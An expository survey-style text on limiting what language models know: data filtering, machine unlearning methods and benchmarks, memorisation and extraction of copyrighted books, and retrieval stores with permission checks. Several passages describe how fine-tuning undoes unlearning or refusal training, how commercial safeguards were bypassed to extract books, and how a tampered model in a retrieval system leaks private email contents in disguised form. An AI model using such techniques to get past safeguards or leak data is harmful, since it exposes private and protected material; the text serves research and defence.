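The models were small, with 1.7 billion weights, and the team fine-tuned them on practice questions for each test. The software also replaced names with placeholders in the questions and passages, then restored them in the answers. The advantage over ordinary models may not carry over to large commercial systems. The more basic finding, that a model can use a fact it never learned, matches the result of the open-book test. The pricing program in the earlier example used a rival's lease in the same way.

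### A long procedure

A model can also receive a whole rulebook at runtime, but following one is harder than repeating a fact from it. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with expert-written tasks that depend on documents with new or very obscure content. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), it has 1,899 tasks, including applying an unfamiliar system of rules and carrying out a procedure step by step. The documents average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest run to 65,000.

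OpenAI's GPT-5.1 performed best in the original study, but it solved only 0.9% of the 1,000 tasks from which the researchers removed the documents. So nearly all of a model's success on this test must come from what it reads at runtime.

A model can fail a task even when it has the document. Graders check an average of about 17 requirements per task, so a model can understand most of a procedure and still miss a condition. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* compared twelve methods for getting more out of the documents and found only limited gains over putting the full text in the context. GPT-5.1 is more than a year old, and newer models may well do better. Still, a ban on training with a manual probably reduces a system's performance more than a ban on training with a single fact, even if the system can open the manual at any time.

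### A skill that needs practice

Programming is a good test of a skill because a few examples show what a program looks like but give little practice at writing one. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a series of models on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They gave the models problems to solve in Python, along with several working programs as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem.

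The models solved a few of the problems, always with a one-line program or a small change to an example. In one case, the context included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size, and all the models remained far behind models of the same design trained on the modern web.

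Lack of practice only partly explains these results. Scanned books contain many transcription errors, which make training less efficient, and a handful of examples is a poor substitute for a textbook. A stronger model with a full Python manual in its context might do much better. Even so, the gap between these results and those of the open-book test is large. A model could answer the biology questions by finding the answer in a paragraph, but to solve the Python problems it had to produce something new using a method it had barely seen.

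Further training restores a skill much more effectively. Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion weights on text from which they had removed 97% of the usual material about Rust, another programming language. When the model completed Rust functions, 18% of its attempts compiled, meaning the computer accepted them as valid programs, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After they trained it further on unfiltered text, using 13% as much text as in the original training, 37% of its attempts compiled, compared with 41% for an unfiltered model that was also trained further.

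On the simpler task of predicting Rust terms, the filtered model started at 52% accuracy and the unfiltered one at 76%. Closing half that gap took only 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same point. Across their experiments, Marosi and Antal found that regaining a skill takes fewer resources as models improve, and they conclude that filtering delays a capability.

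The model regained its Rust skill through changes to its weights, so this is not a case of ununlearning. The result still matters for anyone writing a rule, because if a training-time restriction covers the original training but not later fine-tuning, a company can recover most of a withheld skill at a small fraction of the original cost. If the restriction covers both, the model can acquire the skill only from its context, which is much less effective.

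### Where filtering still helps

The argument for runtime rules assumes that the user has the missing material or can easily get it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous text with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. Filtering is more useful when the material is obscure or only an expert would know what to look for. An unfiltered model might supply such material in response to a vague question, while a filtered model depends on the user or its own search to find it.

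This reply gets weaker as AI agents get better at research. A person with a search engine may not know which papers matter or how they fit together, but an agent might work that out from general scientific knowledge that no reasonable filter would remove. The agent then adds a good deal to what the person could do alone, even though every document was public.

The case for filtering training data is stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer, where no provider screens the questions or controls the retrieval store, so any protection must be in the weights.

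Filtered weights resist tampering fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the forbidden topic, and the models still performed worse on it than the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking alone failed after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. In the medical experiments, Rathi and Radford found that an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo a leading unlearning method. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with pre-training steps that actively made the model worse at medical text. At 1 billion weights, this model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

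Such an attack needs little computing power. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Good data may be harder to get. The WMDP papers and test questions, which cover harmless stand-ins for dangerous subjects, cost more than $200,000 to produce. That might deter an amateur, but probably not a well-funded group. Resistance to fine-tuning also doesn't help against a user who already has the right document and pastes it into the prompt.

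When a model runs on the provider's own servers, its ability to use withheld material at runtime can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive scientific material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, such as vetted biologists. If the same knowledge were in the weights, the provider would have to rely on the model to refuse everyone else. With a filtered model, the provider can grant or withdraw access by changing a permission.

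The provider would still have to stop other users from supplying the material themselves. Screening is never perfectly reliable, and the filter limits the damage when it fails. If a user gets a forbidden question past the screening, an unfiltered model may answer from its weights, whereas with a filtered model the user also has to get the source material into the context.

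## Can a trained model be made to forget?

Data filtering works only if a developer knows before training what to leave out. Often the need to remove something becomes clear only after training. A person may ask a company to erase their records, a court may rule that a company had no right to use a dataset, or a developer may find that a model knows something dangerous. Unlearning alters the trained model and is meant to remove the unwanted data or knowledge. It works reliably for some small models whose developers planned for it. In large language models, most methods make knowledge harder to reach without removing it, and further training can make it accessible again.

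### Exact and approximate unlearning

Suppose a company trained a model on a dataset D and now has to make the model forget part of that data, F (the "forget set"). The obvious standard is a model trained on D without F. Many different models meet this standard, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights.

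Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, dealt with this by comparing distributions, meaning all the models that a procedure could produce and how likely each one is. Unlearning is exact if:

```
distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F)
```

Whether unlearning is exact depends on the procedure. Nobody can confirm it by inspecting one set of weights, because training with or without the removed data could in principle produce the same weights.

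Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions are close by some chosen measure. Researchers can sometimes prove how close they are for simpler models, but for language models they usually pick some tests and check whether the altered model behaves like a retrained one. Many studies skip the retrained model and count only how often the altered model fails questions about F. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that such results should not count as unlearning. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, even though a retrained model might still answer some of them from other material.

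### Why weights have no row to delete

Removing one record's effect from a model is hard because each training update starts from the weights left by the earlier ones. If a rival's lease slightly changes a pricing model's weights at step 1,000, every later step starts from a different point. Subtracting the original change would not undo its effect on the later steps, and Bourtoule and colleagues point out that there is no efficient way to measure that effect in a deep network. The most convincing remedy is to go back to weights saved before the model trained on the lease, or to the very beginning, and repeat the rest of the training without it.

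### Retraining all or part of a model

Full retraining is exact by definition. It is routine for a pricing model such as RealPage's, but for a large language model it means repeating all of pre-training, which is often too expensive.

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, proposed by Bourtoule and colleagues, reduces the retraining needed to forget a record by limiting how far each record's influence spreads. Suppose a company needs 100 hours to train a model on its whole dataset. It divides the data into 20 shards and trains a separate model on each, which takes about five hours per shard. To make a prediction, it combines the 20 models' outputs by vote. Within each shard, the company adds the data in 50 slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.

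Now someone asks the company to delete a record in slice 41 of one shard. The company loads the copy it saved before training on slice 41, deletes the record and repeats the last ten stages. If all the stages take equally long, this takes one hour instead of 100. Deleting a record in the first slice would take five hours.

Sharding saves less time as requests accumulate. Twenty requests scattered at random would affect about 13 of the 20 shards, and 60 requests would affect about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only with fewer than three requests per shard.

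In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. For 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs, it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model that had already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA can't remove anything the starting model learned.

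These results explain why nobody runs a large chatbot this way. A language model that saw only a twentieth of the text would be weak. A company also has to set up the shards before training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers cannot apply such methods to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Research on SISA continues with small image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026).

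### Changing the weights directly

The methods that need less compute start from the finished model and adjust its weights. One of these, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to make the unwanted text less likely, but it has no built-in stopping point. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied it to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, to remove the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. The model's score on that test fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, the same as guessing. But its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 82.4% to 28.1%, and it could no longer solve any school maths problems.

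Gradient difference tries to prevent this by also training on material the model should keep. The software minimises a combined error, or "loss", in which α sets how much the kept material counts:

```
loss = −(loss on F) + α × (loss on kept material)
```

Preference-based methods use a technique that developers also use to make chatbots polite. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats unwanted answers as bad examples and penalises them in a way that avoids the runaway damage caused by gradient ascent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can train the model to prefer "I don't know" to the real answer.

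Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) interferes with the model's internal processing. As a model reads, each layer turns the text into a list of numbers, h, and passes it on. RMU picks a layer and trains the model so that forbidden text produces numbers close to a fixed random direction, u. The layers above then receive something close to noise. For ordinary text, RMU keeps the numbers near their old values:

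```
loss = |h(forbidden text) − c·u|² + α × |h(ordinary text) − h_old(ordinary text)|²
```

Here c sets how far RMU pushes the model's activations. After RMU, a model tends to give useless answers about the forbidden subject, rather than answering like a model that had never read about it.

Some methods called unlearning leave the model's weights unchanged. *Divergence Decoding* (2026), for example, uses auxiliary models to steer the main model's output at runtime. Anyone who has the main model's weights can run it without the auxiliary models.

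### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks dominate the field, according to *K-Bench* (2026), and they measure quite different things.

*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes TOFU as a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, apply an unlearning method to the pairs about some authors, and compare the result with a model that never trained on those pairs. The main score tests whether the two models show the same pattern of confidence in right and wrong answers. This comparison comes closest to the definition of approximate unlearning, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later studies dropped it.

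A model can stop giving the correct answers while still assigning them a high probability, as figures in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) show. After DPO, a model's answers about the authors it was meant to forget scored 36 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 42 after gradient difference. DPO did better by that measure, but the DPO model still gave the correct answers a probability score of 84, compared with 9 after gradient difference.

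MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether a model can still reproduce the text or answer questions about it, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. It also checks whether the model remains useful and whether the method still works for large deletions and repeated requests.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on the biology questions in WMDP, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison and no defined set of records to remove, so Yoon and colleagues describe it as a measure of suppressed ability.

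Results on WMDP in 2026 vary a lot between models. Jin and colleagues tried nine unlearning methods on three recent open-weight models that originally scored about 80% on the biology questions. Among methods that didn't wreck the model's general abilities, the lowest score was 28.6% on Gemma 4, which is close to guessing, but 37.4% on Intern-S2 and 44.1% on Qwen3.5.

All three benchmarks test only a model's direct answers. *K-Bench* criticises them for ignoring tool calls, retrieved documents and written reasoning. A company could pass the tests while a document it was meant to remove is still in its retrieval store.

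### Does the knowledge leave the weights?

A low score could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer uses it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell these apart. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events, and split them into five groups of 157 questions. They used unlearning methods on all five groups, retrained the model on four, and tested it on the fifth.

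The retraining data contained no answers to the fifth group of questions. If the model's score on that group went back up, the answers must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger divided this score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. They mostly used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers.

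For facts the model learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Making the unlearning stronger did not help much. In one experiment, RMU was applied so strongly that the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

Facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented people's birthdays, and less than 35% came back after unlearning with gradient difference or wrong answers, though the recovery rate was still high with RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, but they tried only one dataset of this kind. As *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains, TOFU and MUSE also add their target material by fine-tuning, while WMDP tests knowledge from general training. Good results on TOFU and MUSE may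 therefore exaggerate how well a method works on pre-training data.

The test can show that knowledge remains but can't prove that it has gone, because a better attack might still find it.

Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their altered models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. Qwen3.5's score on the biology questions rose from 44.1% after RMU to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%. Its cybersecurity score recovered only partly, from 27.5% to 40.6%, compared with 57.6% originally.

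Compression can have a similar effect. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Yoon and colleagues list it among the routine changes that can reveal supposedly forgotten information. One likely reason is that some unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can undo those changes.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also explains why unlearning with standard NPO is fragile. The method leaves the model in a narrow valley of the loss surface, where a small change to the weights is enough to undo the unlearning. Newer methods therefore simulate such changes during unlearning to find weights that withstand them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes changing less prominent parts of the model's internal representations, which further training disturbs less.

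### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues think the problem begins with people using one word for several goals. A regulator might want a company to remove certain data, remove what the model derived from it, or stop the model from producing certain outputs. Achieving one of these goals does not guarantee achieving the others.

Removing data may not change what a model produces. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included holiday photographs from places like Disney World. Similarly, if a company deleted everything about one patient, the model might still infer the patient's illness from similar patients and a few details in the prompt.

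Derived knowledge is harder to define because it can come from ordinary material. A model can piece together the concept of a tiger from "big" and "striped", for example, and a high-school chemistry course contains enough to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules.

Yoon and colleagues consider a company that trained a model on another firm's worked maths solutions without permission. Making the model refuse those problems would leave it with any general skill it had gained from them. Under exact unlearning, the model should keep that skill only if a model retrained on the remaining data would also have it.

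Suppressing outputs may require a company to keep the information. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man, for example, has to recognise him. If the law requires a company to remove the data itself, a filter probably won't be enough.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

The strongest reply is to control where knowledge goes during training, since it is hard to extract once it has spread through a network. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues reserved a small part of a language model for biology. When the training text was about biology, only the reserved part could change. For some of the other text, they switched that part off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

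The model had 254 million weights and was trained on Wikipedia. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data and about seven times as many as after unlearning with RMU. Training the model to the same general ability took about 5% more computation.

This approach also handles unlabelled data better than filtering does. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Once the reserved part specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the same part.

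In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. In models with up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module gave nearly the same result as filtering out its subject before training, and one training run replaced five. But they tested recovery with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they don't yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

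Both methods require the developer to choose the subjects before training. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, works on finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. REX adds eight new experts to each layer and trains them on the dangerous text. General text passes only through the old experts, whose dangerous knowledge fades from lack of use. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

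The table shows scores on the biology questions before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Original score | RMU alone | REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1%, then 78.3% | 32.4%, then 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4%, then 82.0% | 29.6%, then 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2%, then 60.8% | 33.6%, then 41.3% |

REX is clearly more durable here, but the comparison favours it. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back during fine-tuning to absorb any dangerous knowledge, then removed them again. A developer can do that before publishing a model, but someone who downloads the published weights doesn't have those experts, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model would resist that person's fine-tuning. RMU also accounts for part of the initial drop. On Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the score only to 64.3%, and RMU caused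 the rest of the drop.

Even so, these experiments are good evidence that removal can be more than superficial. This evidence applies to removing a whole subject that the developer can identify in advance. It is much less relevant when a person asks a company to delete a few records from a model it has already trained.

### Which legal demands could each method meet?

The table gives a rough match between legal or regulatory demands and the methods available. "Direct changes" means gradient methods, preference-based methods and RMU.

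| Demand | Full retraining or SISA | Direct changes | Removable parts | Output filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one person's records | Yes, if the company finds every copy | Not with certainty | Only if the part holds those records and the company deletes it | No |
| Retrain without forbidden data, as in the RealPage judgment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Give up a skill gained from data used without permission | Yes, unless the remaining data also teaches it | Unlikely | Only if the developer had isolated that data | No |
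| Stop showing users a certain text or fact | Not reliably | Partly | Partly | Usually, with errors |
| Publish weights without a dangerous subject | Yes, at great cost | Poorly, because fine-tuning restores it | The most promising option | No, because users can switch them off |

When a module can be removed from a model, it matters what happens to the module afterwards. Roland and colleagues want developers to keep the modules and switch them on for trusted users. That suits a safety rule about who may use a dangerous ability, but a company that keeps a module containing someone's personal data has not erased the data.

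Retraining also has a practical limit, because a company can remove only the copies it finds. It may also be unclear whether a request to delete photographs of one person covers family pictures, or pictures in which the person is a stranger in the background. Bogen and colleagues expect courts and regulators to accept reasonable efforts in many cases, and they doubt that the technical methods will improve much soon. The work on removable parts is a reason to be somewhat more hopeful about making models forget dangerous subjects, but their doubt still looks justified for individual records in a large language model.

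## What does cutting off runtime access achieve if the model has already learned the information?

Individual records are hard to remove from a large language model, so a company or regulator may leave the weights unchanged and cut off the model's access to the source it consults. The system then receives nothing new from that source and loses any information it could only look up there. But it keeps what it learned in training, so the effect depends on how much of the material the model memorised.

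Cutting off runtime access keeps most of the information from a small pricing model, which retains only a general rule about tenants. It is less effective if a large language model has retained whole documents.

### How much text do models memorise?

Memorisation means that a model has stored training text in its weights, and extraction means getting the model to output that text. To test for both, researchers usually give a model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues the passage word for word.

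Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran this test on 14 models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. The team moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

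```
p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × ... × p(token 50)
```

The probability that a model will reproduce a whole passage is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the passage only about once in 200 attempts. The team counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, but almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much of two books lies within passages that a model would reproduce at least 1% of the time, and how much within passages it would reproduce at least 50% of the time.

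| Model | Harry Potter, at least 1% | Harry Potter, at least 50% | Sandman Slim, at least 1% | Sandman Slim, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The team then gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and repeatedly fed its own output back to it. The only other text they supplied was chapter headings, when the output would otherwise have ended. The model produced a near-perfect copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, but Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, also reconstructed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens using a model from the same family.

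Chance can't explain these results. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold.

Completing a short passage is weaker evidence of memorization, because a good model can often guess how a sentence ends. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages that were not in it. When ten tokens were missing, the model correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the others, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were probably guesses.

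The same comparison also revealed memorised text that nobody could realistically extract, because it would take too many attempts. For some books, the probability of the model producing a passage was as low as 10⁻²⁷, which was still too high for text it hadn't memorised. Closing a runtime source may be enough to keep such a passage from users, but it doesn't remove every copy.

### Repetition and model size

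A model is much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured this by inserting book passages, artificial biographies and other texts into training data. They randomly chose how often each text appeared, from 0 to 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

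The larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions. When the smaller dataset contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model could almost always identify a missing personal detail if the question included the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset because they made up a smaller share of the training text.

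Timing also affected memorisation. The finished model had not memorised the texts when they were inserted only during the first quarter of training. It memorised more when they were inserted only during the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies of a text in the training data. Models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on data without them. But removing duplicates is only a partial fix, because Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on differently worded versions of a biography could still reveal the person's details.

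*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models also memorise random sequences faster, even though these contain no patterns to learn. So their better recall isn't simply due to understanding language better. But larger models don't recall more of every text. In the table above, Pythia 12B has more of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% level than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

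A model is therefore unlikely to memorise a confidential lease that appears once among billions of documents. It is much more likely to memorise a price list that hundreds of websites have copied, and blocking access to the original source would do little to stop a large model from reproducing that list.

### Refusals and output filters

Developers have several ways to stop a model from revealing what it has memorised. They can train it to refuse certain requests, or add an instruction to its context not to reproduce protected text. They can also run an output filter, a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it.

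Instructions and output filters don't change the model's weights. Refusal training does, but it mainly changes how the model responds to requests, and memorised text can remain in the weights. Ma and colleagues found that further training could undo these protections by changing only a tiny fraction of the weights.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the same books Llama 3.1 405B reproduced at several stages of training. Their measure, coverage, was the share of a book's words that appeared in matching runs of at least five words across many attempts. Coverage reached 92.0% before Meta trained the model to follow instructions, but was only 10.5–24.5% afterwards. The team then fine-tuned the model on novels by Haruki Murakami to expand plot summaries into prose, and coverage of other authors' books rose to 49.7–80.3%.

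The fine-tuning text didn't contain the books the model reproduced, so the model must have memorised them before fine-tuning. In a related test, three other models reproduced almost no long passages after fine-tuning on machine-written stories.

Five-word matches are a generous measure, though. In the tests of those three models on other authors' books, about three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of fewer than ten words. The strongest evidence comes from longer runs, such as the runs of more than 50 words that made up 68.9% of *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output.

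Commercial safeguards can also fail without fine-tuning. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of one Harry Potter book from four commercial systems released in 2025. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

A filter for books, like the filter that has to recognise Spider-Man, needs something to compare answers with. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer along with the title of the book it had been about to reproduce. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of such books in the system that serves the model. Google might instead keep only some kind of digital fingerprint of each book.

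Filters work best on long, distinctive passages. A filter that looks for matching runs of words would miss a paraphrase and would probably let through a figure such as $2,000. To block a confidential rent, it would have to check which apartment the answer was about and whether the user was allowed to see the figure.

### Keeping sensitive material in a retrieval store

A more reliable approach is to keep sensitive material out of training altogether and put it in a retrieval store. Suppose a property manager runs buildings for two competing owners and keeps their leases in one store. A leasing agent who works only on the first owner's buildings asks a chatbot what a two-bedroom apartment last rented for. A well-designed system would handle the question in four steps:

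1. **Permission check.** The software identifies the agent and finds that this account may read only the first owner's leases.
2. **Search.** It searches those leases for the ones most relevant to the question.
3. **Context.** It places the best matches in the model's context, together with the question.
4. **Answer.** The model writes an answer from those leases, and the software can show the agent which ones it used.

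The software has to check permissions before it passes anything to the model. If it searched both owners' leases and only told the model to keep the second owner's rents secret, those rents would already be in the model's context, and a cleverly worded question might draw them out.

If the property manager deletes a lease and its entry in the search index, the next search can't find it. If the agent moves to another job, the manager can withdraw the agent's permission, and the agent's next question will fail the permission check. Neither change requires retraining. The software should also close any open conversations, because their contexts may still contain leases that the agent can no longer look up.

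### What does a retrieval store cost in accuracy?

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, gave an early demonstration of this design for copyrighted and private text. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on public-domain text and permissively licensed software, and put riskier material, such as news, books and emails, in a store that the model used only at runtime.

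They tried two ways of using the store. One was ordinary retrieval, as in the leasing example. The other worked on every token. The software found places in the store where the preceding text resembled what the model was reading, noted which token came next in each, and combined those tokens with the model's own prediction:

```
P(next token) = λ × P(model) + (1 − λ) × P(store)
```

Here λ sets how much weight the model's own prediction receives. The team measured performance with perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

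| System | Average perplexity on eight kinds of text |
|---|---|
| SILO without a store | 19.0 |
| SILO with ordinary retrieval | 16.9 |
| SILO with token-by-token retrieval | 12.0 |
| Pythia, trained mostly on riskier text | 11.3 |

Token-by-token retrieval closed about 90% of the gap with Pythia, a model of similar size. Ordinary retrieval, which is closer to how most chatbots use documents today, closed only 27%. Modern models use their context much better than a small model from 2023, so the remaining gap may now be smaller. The test was made easier, though, because the model could consult a store of the same kind of text used in each test. Both methods were also much slower than using the model alone.

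SILO also showed that deleting books from the store can immediately remove most of their benefit to the model. It measured the model's perplexity on each Harry Potter book while keeping that book out of the store. The average was 12.9 with the other six books in the store and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 of the model with no store.

### Removable experts

A retrieval store supplies facts and passages well but is less useful for skills that need practice. FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed to provide the benefits of training while keeping some control at runtime. It is a mixture-of-experts model, like those used in some of the unlearning experiments, but each expert belongs to a different data owner.

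Each data owner starts with the same public model and trains one expert on its own data, without changing the shared parts. The owner contributes the expert's weights but keeps the data. An operator can combine the experts or leave one out for a particular user. Only that expert was trained on the owner's data, so leaving it out removes the data's influence from the model's answers.

Researchers simulated private datasets with seven collections, including news, code and academic papers. The public model averaged 42.4 across 31 tasks, and the combined model averaged 52.4. When they removed the news expert, the combined model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

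The FlexOlmo paper measures how keeping the data separate affects performance by comparing a smaller version of FlexOlmo with a model that could train on all the data together. FlexOlmo scored 47.8 and the unrestricted model scored 51.5, but the unrestricted model used twice as much computing power for training. With equal computing power, the unrestricted model saw only half as much data and scored 46.3.

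An expert can still reveal some of its training data while it is switched on. Shi and colleagues gave models the beginnings of 10,000 maths documents and counted how many the models reproduced almost exactly. The rate was 0.1% for a public model not trained on the maths data, 1.6% for a model trained on it and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its maths expert. For sensitive data, the team recommends differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the weights.

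FlexOlmo also gives coarser control than a retrieval store. An operator can switch off the news expert immediately, but must retrain it to remove a single article.

*FlexMoRE* (2026) builds on the idea by replacing some of the full-size experts with much smaller additions to the public model. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) introduced BAR, which extends separate training to the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. BAR scored 49.1 across seven categories, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. It fell furthest behind in programming, where it scored 49.9 and the retrained model scored 59.6.

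BAR makes it easier to add or replace an expert but weakens the guarantee that data can be removed. Freezing the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, worked poorly in these later stages, so Morrison and colleagues let some experts change them and then averaged the results. Deleting an expert would leave its contribution to that average in place. A data owner who has withdrawn permission might reasonably object to this, though it matters little to a developer who wants better maths skills.

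### How information leaks from a store

Moving information into a store makes it easier to control, but the model can still repeat whatever it retrieves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in retrieval systems, warns that a store without proper controls may return a private record just because it closely matches the question. In many organisations, employees may have access to every stored document. They may also put personal information in a file without realising the system will later index it.

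A legitimate search can also retrieve more than the user asked for. In an example from *RAGLeak* (2026), a user asks for the dates of a golf tournament. The system finds them in an email that also contains phone numbers and a home or office address. A normal model answers with the dates alone, but a model that an attacker has tampered with can pass on most of the email in disguised form. Storing documents in smaller pieces would reduce this risk but might separate facts that belong together.

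Defences that limit which documents a search returns help only partly. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) tested a stricter relevance threshold that blocked about half of the relevant documents, and an attacker could still extract a substantial amount of private data. The threshold would also make the system less useful to everyone else.

An operator can delete only the copies it knows about. Besides the original document, a retrieval system may keep extracts in its search index, recent answers in a cache (a temporary store that saves repeating the same work), and retrieved passages in its logs, and there may also be backups. The lists of numbers used for searching can be sensitive too, because attacks described in *SoK* can reconstruct the original data from them. Deleting logs is a particular problem because an auditor may need them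 as evidence of what the system consulted.

### When the weights and the store disagree

A retrieval store gives the operator much less control if the model has already learned a different version of the same information. Researchers test for this conflict by asking a question without any documents, then asking it again with a document that contradicts the model's first answer. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) classifies the second answer by whether it matches what the model learned, the document, or neither.

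Whether a model follows a document or its learned answer depends heavily on the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments that seem to disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in a passage and found that models kept their learned answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent, convincing passages, and models followed them 96% of the time. The quality of the evidence probably explains much of the difference. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that models were more likely to rely on what they had learned when the document was implausible.

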